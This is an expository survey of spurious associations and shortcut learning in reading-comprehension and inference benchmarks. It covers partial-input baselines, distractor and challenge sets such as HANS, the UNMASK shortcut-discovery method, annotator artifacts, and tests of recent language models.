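# Spurious associations in language benchmarks, and what counterfactual examples and contrast sets do about them

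## Reading-comprehension benchmarks and what makes an association spurious

In machine reading comprehension, a system answers questions about a passage of text. Researchers in natural language processing use this task to measure how well a system understands what it reads. They test systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of passages, questions and correct answers, with a rule for scoring a system's answers. In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) defend the method by postulating that any person or machine that can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it.

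A benchmark contains only the questions people wrote for it, and these are far from arbitrary. Some feature of the question or passage often predicts the correct answer (the label) without being what makes it correct. This correlation is a *spurious association*. An *artifact* is a spurious association that comes from how people collected or wrote the examples. A model that relies on an artifact, or on only part of the evidence, instead of the intended reasoning has learned a *shortcut* and can still score highly.

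### Tasks and datasets

In extractive question answering, the system must copy its answer word for word from the passage. The best-known dataset in this format is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Paid online workers wrote its 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the text. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 96,567 questions designed so that a system could not answer them by finding one sentence. They require counting, sorting or arithmetic, so the answer may be a number that appears nowhere in the passage. For example, one question asks how far the price of a painting exceeded its estimate, when the passage gives only the two amounts.

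Other formats give the system a short list of answers to choose from. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google's search engine, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?", each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph. In multiple-choice reading comprehension, the system picks one of several written options. The dataset RACE uses stories and short essays, with four options per question.

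Researchers ran many of the key experiments on two tasks related to reading comprehension. In natural language inference (NLI), the system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 such pairs. Workers saw a photo caption and wrote one new sentence for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, puppies running to catch a stick as neutral, and pets sitting on a couch as a contradiction. In sentiment classification, a simpler task, the system decides whether a review is favourable. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which most papers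 call IMDb, has 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing.

### Exact match and token F1

For tasks with a fixed list of answers, the score is accuracy, the share of examples the system gets right. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the same answer. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" gets about 62% accuracy. SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so a constant guess gets about a third.

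Copied spans need something more forgiving, because two good answers may differ by a word. Rajpurkar and colleagues used two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives credit for overlapping words. Suppose that the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". Without the article the reference has four words, and the system has found two of them:

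- precision (share of the system's words that are in the reference) = 2/2 = 1
- recall (share of the reference's words that the system found) = 2/4 = 0.5
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

Exact match for the same answer is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the system gets its best score among them, and the benchmark reports the average over all questions. Human answers to SQuAD's test questions reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and most of the shortfall came from harmless differences like the one above. On DROP, a wrong number with the right unit would get half credit under this F1. For example, "10 yards" against "12 yards" would score 0.5. Dua and colleagues therefore set F1 to 0 whenever the numbers don't match.

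All these measures compare the system's answer with a stored one. How the system arrived at its answer does not enter into them.

### Fine-tuning and the random split

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, describes how models of that period reached their benchmark scores. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict missing words in a large body of text, which for BERT, Google's 2018 model, contained 3.3 billion words. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the benchmark's own labelled examples, adjusting the network's weights until its outputs agree with the labels. Results on BoolQ give an idea of how much each stage adds. The best model that Clark and colleagues trained only on BoolQ's questions reached 69.6% accuracy. BERT reached 80.4% after they trained it first on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied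 premises, and then on BoolQ. Human annotators reached 90%.

The last stage is to test the model on examples it has not seen. Designers usually collect one dataset and divide it at random, but keep related examples together. Rajpurkar and colleagues assigned whole articles to the training, development or test portion, Dua and colleagues did the same with passages, and Bowman and colleagues let each photo caption occur in only one portion. This prevents a model from succeeding by remembering a passage from training, but it does not remove patterns that occur throughout the dataset.

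Suppose a dataset has 100,000 NLI pairs, of which 2,000 have the word "not" in the hypothesis, and 1,600 of those are contradictions. If a random tenth of the data is used as the test set, it will contain about 200 hypotheses with "not", and about 160 of these will be contradictions, give or take six. The rule "if the hypothesis contains 'not', answer contradiction" is therefore right 80% of the time in training and very nearly 80% of the time in the test. A larger dataset does not help, because the two percentages get closer as the samples grow.

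Linzen uses the same word as his example. Workers asked to write a contradiction often just negated the premise, and models trained on their sentences learned to answer "contradiction" when a sentence contained a negation. That inference is invalid, since "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping". The cue is still in the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction for a model that sees only SNLI's hypotheses.

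The same problem occurs in image classification. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, so it had learned position. A held-out test set can reveal overfitting, where a model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that are absent from new ones, but it can't reveal a shortcut whose cue is also present in the new examples.

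Evidence that random splits flatter models comes also from direct comparison. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), as *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports across a varied set of language tasks, found

 that they consistently overestimate how well a model will do later. The standard splits that come with a dataset were slightly better, and even splits that the experimenters had deliberately skewed often gave too rosy a picture. These gaps reflect every difference between old and new text, and artifacts are only one of them.

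### When an association is spurious

*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) takes its definition of "spurious" from causal inference. An association is spurious if it is due to confounding, meaning that a third factor influences both the feature and the label, rather than to a direct or indirect causal path between the two. This is more precise than the sense used so far, which was roughly "not what the designers intended". It can be tested by changing the feature, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the old label is still correct. If it is, the association was spurious.

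A medical case that Geirhos and colleagues describe fits the definition. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others. The hospital is the confounder because it accounts for both the token and the patient's chance of being ill. Swapping the token for another hospital's would not change the patient's lungs.

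In causal-inference notation, which Kaushik and colleagues don't use, let A be the feature, Y the correct label, and do(A = a) the act of setting the feature to a by hand. For a spurious feature, P(Y | A = a) varies with a, but P(Y | do(A = a)) does not. The first is the probability of the label among examples observed with A = a, and the second is its probability after someone edits the feature to a.

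Standard supervised learning uses only the mutual information between features and label, which is the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. This depends only on how often the two occur together, so a metal token and a shadow on the lung in a chest X-ray could have the same mutual information with the label. Someone who knows what the label means has to decide which association is spurious, which is why Kaushik and colleagues used human editors to revise their film reviews and sentence pairs.

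The test is harder to apply to text than to X-rays. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a tool that separates a sentence into independent factors. Some suspect words also affect the correct label. A film's genre is an easy case, because replacing the genre word in a review does not turn praise into complaint. "Not" is harder, because inserting it into a hypothesis often does change the correct label. Predicting "contradiction" from "not" regardless of the premise is still spurious. Such cases contribute to a dispute over definitions, in which one side would treat any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious.

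### The library that burned down

A model can answer a reading-comprehension question correctly by using a shortcut. Suppose the passage is "The library burned down in 1931" and the question is "When did the library burn down?" A careful reader finds the statement about the fire and takes its date. A model may instead follow a cruder rule and return the date because the question begins with "when". Both answer 1931 and get full marks.

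If the passage continues "It opened in 1904," the correct answer is still 1931, but the crude rule has two candidates and no way to choose between them. The edit is also an instance of the causal test, because 1931 is no longer the only date in the passage and the correct answer hasn't changed. Other shortcuts, such as "return the first date," still give 1931. That one fails only if the sentence about the opening is moved to the front or the question asks when the library opened. Contrast sets, which put an example beside small edits of itself, grew from this kind of comparison.

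Choosing the only date in a passage is sound elimination only if the passage is certain to contain the answer. Asked when the library burned down, and given "The library burned down. The school opened in 1931", the crude rule still returns 1931, although the passage does not date the fire. Gardner and colleagues blame most of the shortcuts in existing datasets on this guarantee of an answer, and their example is a "What year" question about a passage with one year in it. An early result on SQuAD fits this explanation. Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression baseline had an F1 of 72.1% on dates against 51.0% overall, which they attribute to the small number of plausible candidates. They also note that most date answers are a single word, which makes them easier to get exactly right, so the score does not isolate the effect of the shortcut.

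### Why it matters

Suppose that 70% of the date questions in a benchmark come with a passage that contains one date, and the rest with a passage that contains two. A model that returns the only date, and guesses when there are two, scores 70% + 15% = 85%. This score doesn't show reading skill, because the model uses nothing in the question beyond the word "when". On a newspaper archive where only 10% of the passages have a single date, the same model scores 10% + 45% = 55%, because the correct date is less often the only one. A system that reads would score 100% on both.

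Real models have behaved similarly. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier can do well on NLI data without seeing the premise. BERT reached seemingly near-human accuracy on the same task, but *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recounts how its accuracy fell to chance or below on test sets where its usual cues pointed to the wrong label.

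Large language models have replaced BERT, and they usually answer benchmark questions from a prompt, without fine-tuning on the benchmark's training portion. Linzen recommended test-only benchmarks because fine-tuning can teach a model a dataset's accidental regularities. Skipping fine-tuning removes one way for a model to learn the shortcut, but it doesn't make the score easier to interpret. If every passage in the test has only one date, a model that reads the passage and a model that just picks the date get the same score. The old datasets also remain in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluates large language models on the 10,000 development pairs of SNLI.

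## Which shortcuts the benchmarks allow, and the tests that reveal them

Reading-comprehension datasets allow several shortcuts, such as returning the only date in a passage. Researchers usually find them by removing or scrambling something a reader would need and checking how much of the score remains, or by adding something a reader would ignore and checking how far the score falls. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) collects many of these experiments.

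### Five shortcuts

Matching the answer's type to the question word works for more than dates, since a question that begins with "who" nearly always asks for a person. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) tested a program that ignores the rest of the question and returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". On four of their five datasets, its F1 score was between 40% and 52% of a fine-tuned BERT's.

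Word overlap is another cue, because many questions repeat the wording of the sentence that answers them. Ho and colleagues give an example from SQuAD in which the question asks what one has to find to tell a normal fault from a thrust fault. The passage has a sentence that begins "Finding the key bed" and continues in almost the same words as the question. A model only has to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and return the phrase that the question lacks. Sen and Saffari found that more of their models answered a question correctly when more of its words occurred in the passage. Such questions could be easier for anyone, but high overlap also made more of the models return an answer when the passage contained none, which is harder to explain without the shortcut.

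Models can also learn where in a passage answers tend to be. Ko and colleagues (2020), whose work the survey describes, trained models only on SQuAD examples with the answer in the first sentence, and the models did much worse on the ordinary development questions. Models trained on ordinary SQuAD data seem to rely on position less. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of the test passages, a BERT model trained on the unmodified data lost only five points of F1.

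Some datasets contain multi-hop questions, which are supposed to require facts from two or more paragraphs. To answer "In which city was the architect of the Halden library born?", a model should need one paragraph that names the architect and another that gives her birthplace. If only one paragraph mentions anybody's birth, the model can answer from that paragraph without identifying the architect. Min and colleagues (2019) and Chen and Durrett (2019) built models that could not combine information across the text, and these still answered a large portion of the multi-hop questions. Tang and colleagues (2021) split such questions into their steps. According to Ho and colleagues, models often got the steps wrong after answering the whole question correctly.

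The last shortcut comes from pretraining. A model that has often read that Washington is a city may give that answer whatever the passage says. Benchmarks built on Wikipedia rarely reveal this, because their passages mostly agree with common beliefs. For *Locke's Holiday*, Søgaard (2021) wrote 20 short passages that don't. One is "Washington is a number. Boston is a city." When asked "What is Washington?", two reading systems answered "a city". Human annotators gave 60 correct answers out of 60 across the 20 questions.

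Søgaard then turned the 20 passages into templates for a larger test set, AUTO-LOCKE. For each template, a program picked a random noun to ask about and a random answer, and filled the remaining slots with words close in meaning to the first noun. This produced 11,699 items such as "Ranch is a lobe. Vineyard is an inn," with the question "What is ranch?" Of the four systems, the one that did best on SQuAD 2.0 is based on RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT. Its F1 was 89.4% on SQuAD 2.0 and 39.0% on AUTO-LOCKE. An older system, ELMo-BiDAF, went from 62.3% to 34.6%.

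The scores only partly support Søgaard's conclusion that newer and stronger models suffer more from belief bias. ELMo-BiDAF beat the RoBERTa system on exact match (30.4% against 26.7%) but scored lower on F1, and the oldest system scored below both on both measures. It's also unclear how much of the drop is due to beliefs. For the passage "Bondsman is a winning post. Megillah is a giantism," one system answered that a bondsman is "Megillah", which nobody believes. Sentences this odd may confuse a model because it has seen nothing like them. The hand-written passages are better evidence, but there are only 20.

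### Hiding part of the input

In a partial-input test, the experimenter removes the same part of every example, such as the question, from the training and test data, then trains a new model on the rest. If the model does better than always guessing the most common answer, the remaining part must contain cues to the answer.

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested five reading-comprehension datasets by hiding the passage in one experiment and the question in another. The most extreme result that Ho and colleagues report comes from bAbI, a collection of artificial reading tasks. On one task, a model given only the question scored 91%, while the best ordinary model scored 93%.

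The same test for NLI hides the premise. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* sets out a recent version. A pretrained network turns the words of the hypothesis into a vector z of length d. A final layer then computes a probability for each of the three labels:

p = softmax(Uz + c)

Here U is a 3 × d table of weights, c is a list of three constants, and softmax turns any three scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(y), which is small when the model gives the correct label y a high probability. The calculation never uses the premise, so if hypotheses contained no cues to the label, the model could do no better than always predicting the most common one.

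Models that see only the hypothesis, without the premise, score far above chance on SNLI. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, and Poliak and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, both trained such models. Accuracy reached about 69%, against a chance level near 33%. A model that labeled 54% of the hypotheses correctly and guessed the rest at random would get the same score, since 0.54 + 0.46/3 ≈ 0.69. Fact-checking data have a similar problem. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) recounts that on FEVER, where a system judges a claim against evidence, models that see only the claim are competitive with models that see both.

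A quicker variant shortens only the test questions and leaves the training unchanged. Sugawara and colleagues (2018) kept the first few words of each question and found that, in many datasets, a model can answer a large number of questions from those words. Sen and Saffari repeated the experiment with BERT on five datasets: SQuAD 2.0 (which adds 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original), TriviaQA (written by trivia enthusiasts), Natural Questions (typed into Google), QuAC (asked by a "student" about a Wikipedia article) and NewsQA (on CNN articles). All figures in the table are F1.

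| Dataset | Full input | First half of question | First word only | First-entity program | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 30.0 | 70.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 25.2 | 38.7 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 64.5 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 17.2 | 32.4 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 11.3 | 48.2 |

On Natural Questions, BERT kept 68% of its score when the question was cut to a single word like "who" or "when". Some of that score may come from declining to answer rather than from guessing. All five datasets include questions with no answer in the passage, and a model gets full marks on those if it declines to answer.

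### A cue in the data or a rule in the model

A high partial-input score shows that the data contain a cue, but a model that sees the whole input may not rely on it. A hypothesis-only model must rely on such cues, while an ordinary NLI model can also use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this argument in *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*.

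A low score from a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis doesn't prove that the data are clean, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argued in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Some artifacts are visible only when the two sentences are seen together. Suppose that half of the premises and, independently, half of the hypotheses contain the word "red", and that the label is "entailment" exactly when both sentences contain it or neither does. A hypothesis-only model gets 50% on this dataset, and so does a premise-only model, but a rule that checks both sentences for "red" gets 100%. Word overlap is a real artifact of this kind, because counting shared words requires both sentences.

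To find out how a particular model uses the full input, researchers have to control its training data, as Lai and colleagues (2021) did, or change the input and see how the model's answers change.

### Adding and scrambling text

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to SQuAD passages. The sentence contains a name, date or place of the same type as the correct answer but doesn't answer the question. In the example of the library that burned down in 1931, adding "The town hall burned down in 1904" at the end would mislead even a model that looks for a date near "burned down". The systems of the time often failed on such passages.

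Jia and Liang put the distractor at the end, and Søgaard notes that this exploits models' tendency to favour late text. Wang and Bansal (2018) put it in various places, and models remained fragile. Wallace and colleagues (2019) searched automatically for a string of words to insert into any passage, whether or not it fit. Such a string could make a model give the same answer to 72% of SQuAD's "why" questions.

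Distractor tests are fairly easy to interpret because the correct answer stays the same and people can easily find it. Scrambling tests are harder to interpret. Sen and Saffari take the small losses on shuffled passages as a sign that models don't need to learn how a text is organised. But shuffling leaves every sentence intact, and a person could also answer many SQuAD questions from one sentence, so the result is better evidence about the questions than about how BERT answers them. Sugawara and colleagues (2020) similarly concluded from ten datasets and twelve reading skills that most existing datasets may not adequately test those skills.

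In another experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random phrases from the passage. A model trained on this data still got 41% of its normal F1 on SQuAD's answerable questions, which they find suspicious. The model may instead have learned from the other 10%, since a dataset this size still contains several thousand correct examples and the random answers have no pattern to learn.

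They also tested the models on negated questions, turning questions such as "Who was the Norse leader?" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" and counting "no answer" as correct. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 got 97.9%, and the other four got between 24% and 71%. The test rewarded a shortcut, which they then found by looking at the training data. In SQuAD 2.0, 85% of the training questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" are unanswerable, so a model can pass without understanding negation by giving no answer whenever it sees one of these words.

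### HANS

A challenge set tests a suspected shortcut on cases where it gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known challenge set for NLI. HANS targets the rule "if the hypothesis uses the premise's words, answer entailment". The rule works well on ordinary data, where "The nurse thanked the driver at the station" entails "The nurse thanked the driver". It fails when the hypothesis is "The driver thanked the nurse", which has the same words in a different order. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, so a model that always applies the rule gets 50%.

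*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested two standard models on it. BERT trained on MultiNLI got about 52%, although its accuracy on MultiNLI was in the mid-eighties. RoBERTa got 74%, so better pretraining had made the model rely much less on the shortcut without any change to the training set.

HANS shows how a model behaves when given its full input, which a hypothesis-only test can't do. But someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can write a test for it, so a model that passes HANS may still answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "never".

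### Automatic discovery with UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava tried to remove this dependence on human suspicion. In their system, UNMASK, a language model proposes the shortcuts and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such rule splits the premise and hypothesis into words and returns true if they share more than two. Because the rules are code, a computer can check them on the whole dataset. The procedure on MultiNLI has five steps:

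1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes up to five rules for each batch. This gave 625 candidates.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each line of code does what its description says, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 rules remained.
3. A statistical test keeps rules that go with one label more often than chance allows, and repeats the test on pairs it has not used before. The researchers took the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
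4. For each rule, they look at examples where the rule holds but the label is a different one from the label it predicts. If the classifier under study still gives the predicted label unusually often, the rule goes on to the last step.
5. GPT-4o edits examples so that the rule no longer holds but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the rule is now false, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the predicted label falls by more than three points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the rule counts as verified.

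Nine of the ten rules passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows some of them. The odds ratio compares the odds of the predicted label when the rule holds with the odds when it does not, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Rule | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
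| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Both sentences contain an absolute word, and only one of these is negative | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

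The method found these rules without hints, and most were already known, which is reassuring. The three rules with the largest effects all measure word overlap between premise and hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only test would have missed them. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data, but three of the rules that BERT uses had almost no effect on RoBERTa, so an association in a dataset is a poor guide to what a given model has learned from it.

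Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point with the last rule in the table, which has the highest odds ratio and failed for both classifiers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the rule is rare, and they had only 27 edited pairs to test it on. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, about as much as for the negation rule, which passed with 421 pairs. With so few pairs, the test would have missed an effect of that size about two-thirds of the time.

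The test depends on the edits leaving the correct label unchanged. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits from NLI and 50 from a dataset of toxic comments, and found that 45 of the NLI edits and 49 of the others had kept their label. The edits may also change other things about the sentence. GPT-4o removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the fall in probability is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. The system can only find patterns that can be written in one line of code, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style.

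UNMASK verified no shortcuts in film reviews. It found that words such as "superb" and "excellent" go with positive labels, but removing them while keeping the review positive changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because words of praise are part of what makes a review positive.

The run on MultiNLI cost under $10 in model fees. Retraining BERT with the verified rules raised its accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points, to 65%. UNMASK's edits all keep the label, whereas contrast sets mostly use edits that change it, and so test whether a model's prediction changes too.

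### Current models with the question or passage hidden

Large language models are usually tested without fine-tuning, so for the partial-input test, researchers show the model incomplete items and ask for its best answers. A high score may come from cues in the items, general knowledge, or having seen the items during pretraining.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where most questions have four options.

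Some correct answers given without the question plainly rely on a shortcut. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, reasoning that the other things belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

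But Balepur and colleagues argue that not every such success is a flaw. They read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC and found that models also recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the question. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. A student who does this in an exam is using knowledge that the exam is meant to test. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, though these traces passed three standard checks. A model may also be able to guess the question because it has seen it before. The researchers say they can't rule this out, although no guess matched the real question word for word.

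In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) treat the ability to reconstruct a question from its answer options as a possible sign of memorisation. They tested 14 models on medical exam questions, and the strongest reconstructed about one in four. If those models depended on remembered questions, they should do worse on the ones they couldn't reconstruct, but their accuracy held up. Accuracy suffered much more when the options were removed and the models had to produce the answer themselves, falling from an average of 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that fall is expected, since recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

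Models that reason at length may gain more from seeing the answer options than other models do. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks and finds that multiple choice remains a good guide to a model's ability only if the model reasons before it sees the options.

Reading comprehension questions are harder to answer from partial input when the answer is copied from the passage. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for four open OLMo models, of up to 13 billion parameters, with the passage hidden. They correctly answered 2% to 6% of the questions in the original SQuAD and 3% to 9% of those in HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset. On BoolQ they got 36% to 61%, which is no better than always answering "yes". Larger models would know more of the answers. The low scores also don't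 show that SQuAD is free of artifacts, because models can only use the cues of type, overlap and position when they have the passage.

For NLI there are results on newer models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all nouns from the test items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

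With the nouns removed from MultiNLI, systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their accuracy above chance. Qwen3.8-27B kept 63%, falling from 89% accuracy to roughly 68%. On ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled a strong model, the same systems kept only 14% to 29%. Damaging the input can also push a model towards one label, which distorts its score. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items. Its raw accuracy implies that it kept 22%, but correcting for this preference raises the figure to 49%.

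MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorized it. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions to avoid its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With nouns deleted, all eight language models in the study kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. When the researchers instead deleted function words, including negations, the advantage reversed. Memorization can't explain this, since none of the models had seen the items. On the old benchmarks, Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before it answers, departed from the pattern by keeping nearly as much of its performance on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), though these figures come from only 400 items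 per task and aren't corrected for label preference.

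## How artifacts get into a dataset

Many artifacts begin with the people who write the examples. Crowd workers, who do short tasks online for a fee, usually get a task description and a few sample answers, and the samples can influence what they write. SNLI's sample entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* lists "animal" and "outdoors" among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses in the finished corpus. The sample neutral hypothesis described puppies running to catch a stick, and workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose, as "to catch a stick" does here.

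Workers also need a quick way to write a hypothesis for each label. One SNLI premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is only that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them. Workers used the same methods throughout the corpus, making a detail vaguer, adding a plausible reason, or negating something. Another easy way to contradict a photo caption is to write that someone is sleeping, since that rules out almost any activity.

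Even the length of a hypothesis helps predict its label. The simplest way to write an entailment is to delete words from the premise, and 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Sixty percent of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the influence of annotator instructions in 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering. They identified the most frequent wording pattern in each set of sample questions by hand, then searched for it in the finished dataset. On average, the pattern occurred in 73% of the sample questions and about 60% of the collected examples. For DROP, it was "How many" followed by "field goals", "years", "yards", "points" or "touchdowns", which occurred in seven of the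 ten sample questions and 62.5% of the dataset.

Workers might have chosen these wordings anyway because they suit the task. Parmar and colleagues checked this for two of the benchmarks by comparing questions from workers who saw samples with questions from workers who saw none. The usual pattern was much less frequent in the questions written without samples.

A repeated wording pattern is an artifact only if it goes with particular answers. Even if it doesn't, it can inflate scores, because the test questions repeat it too. A model trained only on DROP questions with the pattern had an F1 of 75.7% on test questions with the pattern and 31.8% on the rest. After training on all of DROP, it scored 76.0% with the pattern and 78.9% without it, so most of the gap was due to the missing training examples. On Quoref, whose questions depend on working out which person or thing a phrase refers to,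 a gap remained after full training. The smaller of two models scored 86.7% with the pattern and 73.1% without it, and the larger one scored 92.1% and 81.1%.

### Patterns in DROP

To avoid easy questions, Dua and colleagues chose Wikipedia passages with many numbers, especially summaries of American football games and articles on history. Workers could submit a question only if BiDAF, an older reading system running in the background, answered it wrongly. But BiDAF can only copy its answer from the passage, so workers could usually submit a question that asked for a count.

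Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, found that the questions still have patterns. The most frequent answer to "How many" questions is "2", and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. For example, one passage says that a young king, Charles, sailed to Castile in 1517 and travelled to Barcelona in 1518, and the question asks which of the two he went to first. A model can answer correctly by returning whichever place comes first in the passage, without comparing the dates.

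Some of these artifacts probably come from the source texts. Most types of events in a football game occur only a few times, and historians tend to describe events in chronological order.

Dua and colleagues checked for artifacts and found few. A model that saw only the question scored 8.6% F1, and one that saw only the passage scored 2.3%, which they hoped indicated "relatively small biases". However, the question-only model could only copy its answer from the question, so it couldn't answer "2" unless the question contained a 2. The check therefore could not have found the most obvious artifact in a dataset where two-thirds of the answers are numbers.

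### A few prolific writers

Researchers often recruit a small group of reliable workers and ask them for thousands of examples, so one person's habits can affect a large part of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied this annotator bias in three datasets. MultiNLI had 380 writers for about 400,000 sentence pairs. OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had 84 writers for 5,457 questions, and one writer produced 24% of them. CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, had 132 writers, but five of them wrote about 70% of the questions.

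Adding the writer's identity to each example as an extra input raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone. Its F1 scores for recognising each dataset's five most active writers were between 76% and 91% on CommonsenseQA, but below 50% on MultiNLI.

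The researchers then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, they held out five different groups of five writers who had each contributed few questions. Accuracy on every group was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size, though these test sets had only about 45 to 130 questions. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

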